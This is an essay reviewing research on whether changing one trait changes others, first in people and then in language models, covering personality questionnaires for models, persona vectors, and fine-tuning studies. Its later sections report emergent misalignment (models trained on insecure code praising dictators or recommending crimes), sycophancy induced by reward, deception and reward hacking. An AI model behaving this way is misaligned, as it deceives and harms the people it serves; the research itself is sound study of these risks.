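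The clearest report that changing one trait affects others comes from a study by the psychologist Nathan Hudson, described in the SMU press release *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits*. More than 460 students did weekly tasks for four months. Tasks meant to increase agreeableness, such as asking strangers about themselves, also reduced narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), even in students who wanted more of these traits. The change in agreeableness could not fully explain these reductions, so the tasks probably affected the other traits directly. Students received tasks that matched their own wishes rather than randomly assigned ones. The tasks may work without such matching, because in another of Hudson's experiments, also reported by SMU, conscientiousness tasks worked whether or not people had chosen that trait.

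Trials of this kind also don't establish which individuals benefit. *Interindividual Differences in Treatment Effects of a Personality Change Intervention* reports on 873 people, some of whom used the PEACH app for ten weeks while others waited. The app raised general life satisfaction by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The researchers estimated that the effect was positive for about 30% of participants, absent for 65% and negative for 5%. They based these estimates on participants' initial characteristics, such as sex, relationship status and openness, so the estimates describe the average effect on people with a given profile. Two people with the same profile would get the same estimate, even if the app helped one and made the other less satisfied. Nobody observed the same person's life satisfaction both with and without the app, so the percentages don't give the share of individuals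 who benefited, which the depression trials could only place within a range.

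## Which defenses carry over to a single AI system

Surveys tend to find that people who score high on one desirable trait also score somewhat higher on others. That correlation across people does not imply that training a single AI system to be more honest would also make it kinder or less willing to help with a crime. The AI researcher Owain Evans has suggested, though, that training a system to behave well in a narrow area may make it behave well more broadly, according to a summary of an interview by Zershaaneh Qureshi.

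If this expectation rests on how human traits correlate, it requires two inferences. The first, which the ergodicity critique challenges, is from differences between people to changes within one person. The second is from humans to a machine. Evidence that group data describe individual people would support only the first.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the individual. For a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, it could be the weights (the billions of numbers that the model's behavior depends on), a single conversation, or a character that the model plays when a user asks for one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), an article on this question, notes that one model can behave differently in different conversations and can seem to acquire a new character when a user gets around its safeguards.

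Here, the individual is one set of weights answering as its usual assistant. An occasion is a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in training. Conversations with the same checkpoint are repeated measurements of it. These definitions suit the inference, which is about what happens to a model's other traits when training changes one of them.

### The correlation that training follows

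Adolf and Fried's point that group and individual results can agree without ergodicity is a matter of logic, so it holds for machines too. But it helps even less with them than with people. A survey of people can sometimes rule out certain within-person correlations because it includes some of their daily variation, but it includes no variation from a language model, so it can't rule out anything about one. If honesty and warmth correlate at 0.3 across people, the argument also doesn't let us determine which quantity in the model should equal 0.3.

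For one kind of training, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work out which quantity matters. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Let s be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The model's trait level is the average of s over its answers. After the step, each answer counts ω times as much, so the new level is the average of ω × s. Probabilities still add up to 1, which means that ω averages 1, and therefore

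change in trait level = average of (ω × s) − average of s = covariance of ω and s

Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

Suppose two models each give honest answers half the time and warm answers half the time. In model A, 40% of answers are both, 10% are only honest, 10% are only warm and 40% are neither. In model B, 10% are both, 40% are only honest, 40% are only warm and 10% are neither. Training then makes every honest answer 1.5 times as likely and every dishonest answer half as likely, so the honest share of each model rises from 50% to 75%. Model A's warm share rises to 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 65%, while model B's falls to 35%. The models differ only in how honesty and warmth go together across their own answers, and the calculation does not use the correlation across people.

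Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with an answer suggested by "another person", and training rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestion was right at least half the time during training, rewarding correctness made the trained models so sycophantic that they followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The estimated covariances closely matched the measured change.

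This match doesn't mean developers can foresee such side effects, because the equation is true by definition and calculating ω requires the model from after the training step. Estimates from samples also miss behavior too rare to appear in the sample, even if later training makes it common. The equation does show that the relevant correlation is in the model's own answers.

### Personality questionnaires for language models

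Conditional equivalence would require researchers to model whatever makes humans and language models differ. With people, this meant modeling things like sex, practice or the season. Models differ from people in more ways, and less familiar ones, because a model has no body or childhood, and developers train it toward several good traits at once. Researchers can estimate the effect of practice because people differ in how much they have practiced. But every person has a body and no language model does, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of having a body from that of any other difference between all humans and all models. Conditional equivalence therefore carries over only for differences that researchers can measure in both groups.

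Measurement invariance, the requirement that items relate to a trait in the same way in everyone, is easier to check, and researchers have checked it by giving models personality questionnaires. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two personality questionnaires and 11 tests of related characteristics, and found that larger models trained to follow instructions could give reliable and valid answers. But in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr and colleagues (2023) disputed that such tests are valid for models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) report that models' answers do not reproduce the factor structure that the questionnaires show in people.

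*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews similar failures. When Dorner and colleagues gave a Big Five inventory to three models, the models tended to agree both with items and with their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on the scale. The responses lacked the five blocks of related items found in human data, and the five-factor model fitted badly even where the usual reliability index looked good.

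Reliability can look healthy for the wrong reason, as Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) show in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. For each trait, some items describe its high end ("I worry about things", for neuroticism) and others its low end ("I keep my cool"). An anxious person agrees with the first kind and disagrees with the second, but a respondent who agrees with everything scores high on both. With θ for the trait, b for the habit of agreeing and m for the middle of the scale, a respondent's average answers are

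high-end items = θ + b

low-end items = 2m − θ + b

The covariance between the two averages across respondents is then the variance of the habit b minus the variance of the trait θ. It is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in the habit. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. If r is this correlation, the habit accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the differences between respondents, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, the habit's share was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

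If a questionnaire consists mostly of positive statements, a model that tends to agree will score high on honesty, kindness and diligence alike, and a survey of many models will seem to show that good traits go together. Meyer and colleagues found that this tendency also distorts reliability. Models' answers appeared highly consistent on questionnaires with few or no reversed items, but consistency fell to about zero on balanced ones. Commercial models were less biased than freely downloadable ones, but still more biased than people.

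Plisiecki and colleagues looked for common patterns in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires. One component explained 47.1% of the differences between models, and 32 of the questionnaires correlated with it at more than 0.5 in absolute value. The component had more to do with whether a model attributes inner experiences to itself, and with how socially desirable its answers are, than with general good character. Closely related models could score far apart on it. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, while the highest score of any model was 8.05.

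Some researchers think tests of invariance are too strict. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that they often fail even between human groups, so a failure reveals little about a model. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, the political scientist Christian Welzel rejects strict invariance as a requirement, while Meuleman and colleagues show that violating it distorts conclusions. The objection has some merit when violations are small, such as a few biased items, but here the factor structure is missing and the correlation between opposite items has the wrong sign. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for tests designed for AI, concludes that without invariance, either the test is flawed or personality, if models have any, works differently in them.

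Equal measurement therefore fails for self-report questionnaires. It might still hold for ratings of what models do, since a rater can judge whether an answer is deceptive without asking the model about its character. The experiments below use such ratings.

### Whether a model inherits the structure of human traits

Partial pooling with human data requires exchangeability, which fails because we know many ways a language model differs from people. The human average would also soon have little influence, because a researcher can collect thousands of answers from one model in an afternoon.

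There is a serious counterargument, though, because language models learn from text that people wrote. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, each training example is evidence about which character the Assistant is. Rewarding honest answers would move the model toward characters who answer honestly, and if those characters are usually kind as well, the model would become kinder too.

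On this account, the correlation between people would be the right statistic for predicting changes within one model, as it is for guessing a stranger's agreeableness from their conscientiousness. A person who learns to be punctual remains the same person, but training might in effect replace one character with another. If so, the ergodicity critique would not apply, because the model's traits would change together in the way they correlate across the population of characters.

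Two findings support parts of this account. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) reports that people's answers to two questionnaire items correlate more weakly when a language model rates the items as less similar in meaning. The text alone therefore carries information about which human traits go together. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were trained only on third-person stories about human characters, the Assistant took on traits from characters it resembled.

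Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, compared the whole structure of relationships between traits in human ratings and in a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The human data were volunteers' ratings of about 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave, from which they calculated how each pair of traits correlates across characters. For the model, they adapted persona vectors, a method introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025. They prompted the model to respond to a situation as someone at one end of a scale, then as someone at the other end. They recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and subtracted the average for one end from the average for the other. This gave a direction in activation space that represents the trait. They did this for 385 traits and calculated how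 similar each pair of directions was. The model's table of similarities correlated with the human table at 0.77.

The prompts named characters from the same ratings, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning", which could inflate the agreement. Without the names, agreement fell from 0.775 to 0.635 on the 220 traits where both versions worked, which is still substantial. But Geng and colleagues stress that the ratings reflect people's impressions, not anyone's true dispositions. Fiction writers probably give villains more vices and heroes more virtues than occur together in real people. A model that learned from their stories might therefore link traits more strongly than they are linked in the population psychologists survey.

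The Assistant also need not resemble any one character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, which could make its values a patchwork. It might be honest like one speaker and careless like another. Human data can therefore suggest which traits a developer should check after training, but finding out how much those traits will change requires training the model and measuring the result.

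### Two copies of the same model

Researchers can copy a language model's weights, train one copy and leave the other alone, so they can see how the same model turns out with and without an intervention. They can't do this with a person. This makes the experimental defense stronger for models than for people, since researchers can measure the effect on one model rather than only an average effect over a population.

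In the best-known experiment of this kind, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code. When they then asked the model about matters unrelated to programming, some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they trained another copy on the same kind of code but presented it as material for a security course. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) concludes that the model does not simply learn the code, since the two sets of examples are nearly identical apart from the intent they imply.

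Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) made a fuller set of comparisons in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and produced correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, three times each with different random starting conditions. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The effect also appeared when they trained another model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, which gives the model a score for each answer instead of examples to imitate.

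These experiments show that one bad behavior can bring others along. To find out which ones, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight freely downloadable models on 13 narrow datasets, such as wrong financial advice. They tested each model on 3,202 items covering eight bad behaviors and removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior they calculated

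shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. For all but one dataset, they also trained copies on good answers to the same questions. The average shift was 0.233 after training on bad data and −0.023 after training on good data. The table gives the results of bad training for five of the models, averaged over the datasets.

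| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.438 | 0.698 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.406 | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.224 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

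Domingues and colleagues report that the eight behaviors move largely together, with a single component that raises all eight and explains 77.5% of the variation in the shifts. This resembles the way human traits go together, and the ergodicity critique applies to it. Because the researchers subtracted each dataset's average before the analysis, most of the remaining variation was between models. The component therefore mainly shows that models that become more deceptive than others also tend to become more sycophantic than others, and it doesn't show that the two rise together in any particular model.

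The table shows that deception, hallucination and sycophancy need not change together. In Gemma-4-31B, deception rose by about 12 percentage points, while hallucination and sycophancy hardly changed. The shift of 0.425 makes the rise look larger because the model was already deceptive in 70% of the tests, which left little room for an increase. In Gemma-3-4B, deception rose sharply and sycophancy did not. Qwen3.8-27B didn't change at all, possibly because the fine-tuning method altered only part of its unusual architecture. The eight models' average shifts have a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. A developer with a ninth model would do better to pool it with these eight than with people, but the starting estimate would be very imprecise.

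### Why the behaviors spread

Experiments on a model's internal workings can test whether the spread follows patterns of human character, as the persona account predicts. Persona vectors are useful here because researchers can strengthen or weaken a trait without retraining by adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this technique and the use of the same directions to monitor a model.

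Nadaf used a related method on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The activations therefore differed only because of who was supposed to be speaking. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the directions Nadaf found this way overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

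This is strong evidence that, in this model, the link between narrow and broad misbehavior ran through something like a character, and that this link existed beforehand. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the treatment may have blocked learning in general. Nadaf's fine-tuned copies also didn't reproduce the contrast Betley and colleagues found. Copies trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for copies trained on the same code with an educational purpose.

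Wang and colleagues found a similar mechanism in GPT-4o by comparing its activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. A feature they call the "toxic persona" was active in every misaligned copy. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

Some of these changes are visible in the data before training begins. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes 20 sets of training texts, with five degrees of falsehood for each of four subjects. When a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had not been trained on these texts processed them, its activations moved further toward dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism as the texts became more false. For dishonesty, the median rank correlation within a subject was 0.80. Activation levels differed between subjects, so a developer could compare two datasets about sports this way but could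 not use one cutoff for all subjects.

However, the link between a model's behaviors is not fixed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues trained models to give bad advice in one area without becoming misaligned elsewhere, by penalizing other changes in the models' output. But general misalignment fitted the training data better and was more stable, which may be why ordinary training produces it. The same bad advice can therefore come with or without other bad behaviors, much as faster typing can come with more errors or fewer.

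### Chance in prompts and training runs

The defense based on sampling error mostly doesn't carry over to a language model. If a model misbehaves in 20% of 4,000 independent answers, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. When Domingues and colleagues repeatedly redrew the test items for the same fine-tuned model, its average shift typically changed by only 0.009. The large differences between models in the table are therefore not due to too few answers.

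Two other kinds of chance take its place, in the choice of questions and in the rating of answers. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions, but in 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight after seeing which gave interesting results. *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a model fine-tuned on harmless data seemed misaligned by the usual rating method. Based on a reading of the answers, the post concludes that this method overcounts misaligned answers.

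The other is the training run. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. Two copies of the same model trained on the same data with different seeds can turn out differently. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which repeated its fine-tuning with three seeds, notes that researchers rarely check this because each run is expensive.

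Schreiber and Goldstein checked this by training 12 freely downloadable models on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each. They scored answers from 0 to 10 for alignment and counted a model as emergently misaligned if the insecure copy scored significantly lower than the secure copy. Only two of the 12 models were misaligned with both seeds, and three more were misaligned with one. The table gives the gap between the secure and insecure copies for these five models.

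| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The differences between the two runs imply that a single run typically differs from a model's average across runs by about 0.7 points, more than half the size of some of the effects. Seed 200 also gave the larger gap in all five models, so the two seeds may have differed in something that affected every model, such as the order of the examples. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, so their confidence intervals don't account for variation between runs.

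Seeing both outcomes for one model is therefore less decisive than it first appears, because the outcome varies even when the same model gets the same training. Researchers can repeat the training and average the results. This again gives an average effect, but it still describes the model in question because it is taken over runs of that model instead of over a population of different individuals.

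Replications have also narrowed the finding. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised deception by 23.1 percentage points. In the freely downloadable models, misalignment usually appeared only after the model had learned most of the narrow task, so stopping training early avoided it while preserving 93% of the task performance on average. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more vulnerable, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size.

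*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on a related claim by Wang and colleagues, that about 200 harmless examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave well again. Rao and colleagues first saw an even faster recovery in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, after about 40 examples, but their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The apparent return of good character may have been partly a change in answer length.

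### Training toward good traits

Nearly all of this evidence concerns bad behavior, but developers hope that good traits spread too. Fewer experiments have tested whether they do, and the results are mixed. In *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, written for a course at Harvard, students trained models on aligned answers about bioethics and found improved alignment on environmental policy, a result they call preliminary.

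The control copies in the study by Domingues and colleagues offer a larger test, because they were trained on good answers in a narrow area. On average they shifted by −0.023, a tenth the size of the effect of bad training. Deception fell by 0.114, but hallucination rose slightly, by 0.029. Good training had a smaller effect partly because most of the models rarely misbehaved to begin with. Anti-human statements were practically absent before training and could hardly become rarer, while deception had room to fall. The data are therefore consistent with good behavior spreading weakly, but they don't show that good training improves a model in every respect.

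Other studies trained a whole character instead of a narrow skill. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes training gpt-oss-20b on a written constitution of preferences, such as favoring certain cheeses and American companies. The model learned the preferences and, on one set of tasks, also did less reward hacking. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how work is graded, such as repeating "grateful" in a thank-you note because the grader counts the word. On a set of programming tasks, the model reward hacked about as often as before.

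Some good training has had unwelcome side effects. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training models to avoid risk also increased their preference for immediate reward, in every model tested. Judging from people, we would probably have guessed the opposite, since cautious people seem more likely to save for later. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports misalignment after training on aligned data, in three tasks and four models with three runs of each. The sycophantic arithmetic models are similar, because their training rewarded only correct answers.

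Intuition has not been a reliable guide either. Soligo and colleagues cite a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict that narrow harmful training would have broad effects. These experts presumably knew that human vices tend to go together and still did not make the right forecast. The persona account makes the result look natural in hindsight, but it would have to predict new results correctly before a developer could rely on it.

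The experiments barely depend on the correlations that personality psychologists have measured, because a researcher can train two copies of a model and compare them without surveying anyone. If human data matter, they matter through the text from which the model learned to predict words, in which honest characters may often also have been kind. Even that is uncertain, because Nadaf extracted the persona directions from a model that had already been trained as an assistant, and so could not tell whether the directions came from human text or from the developers' training.
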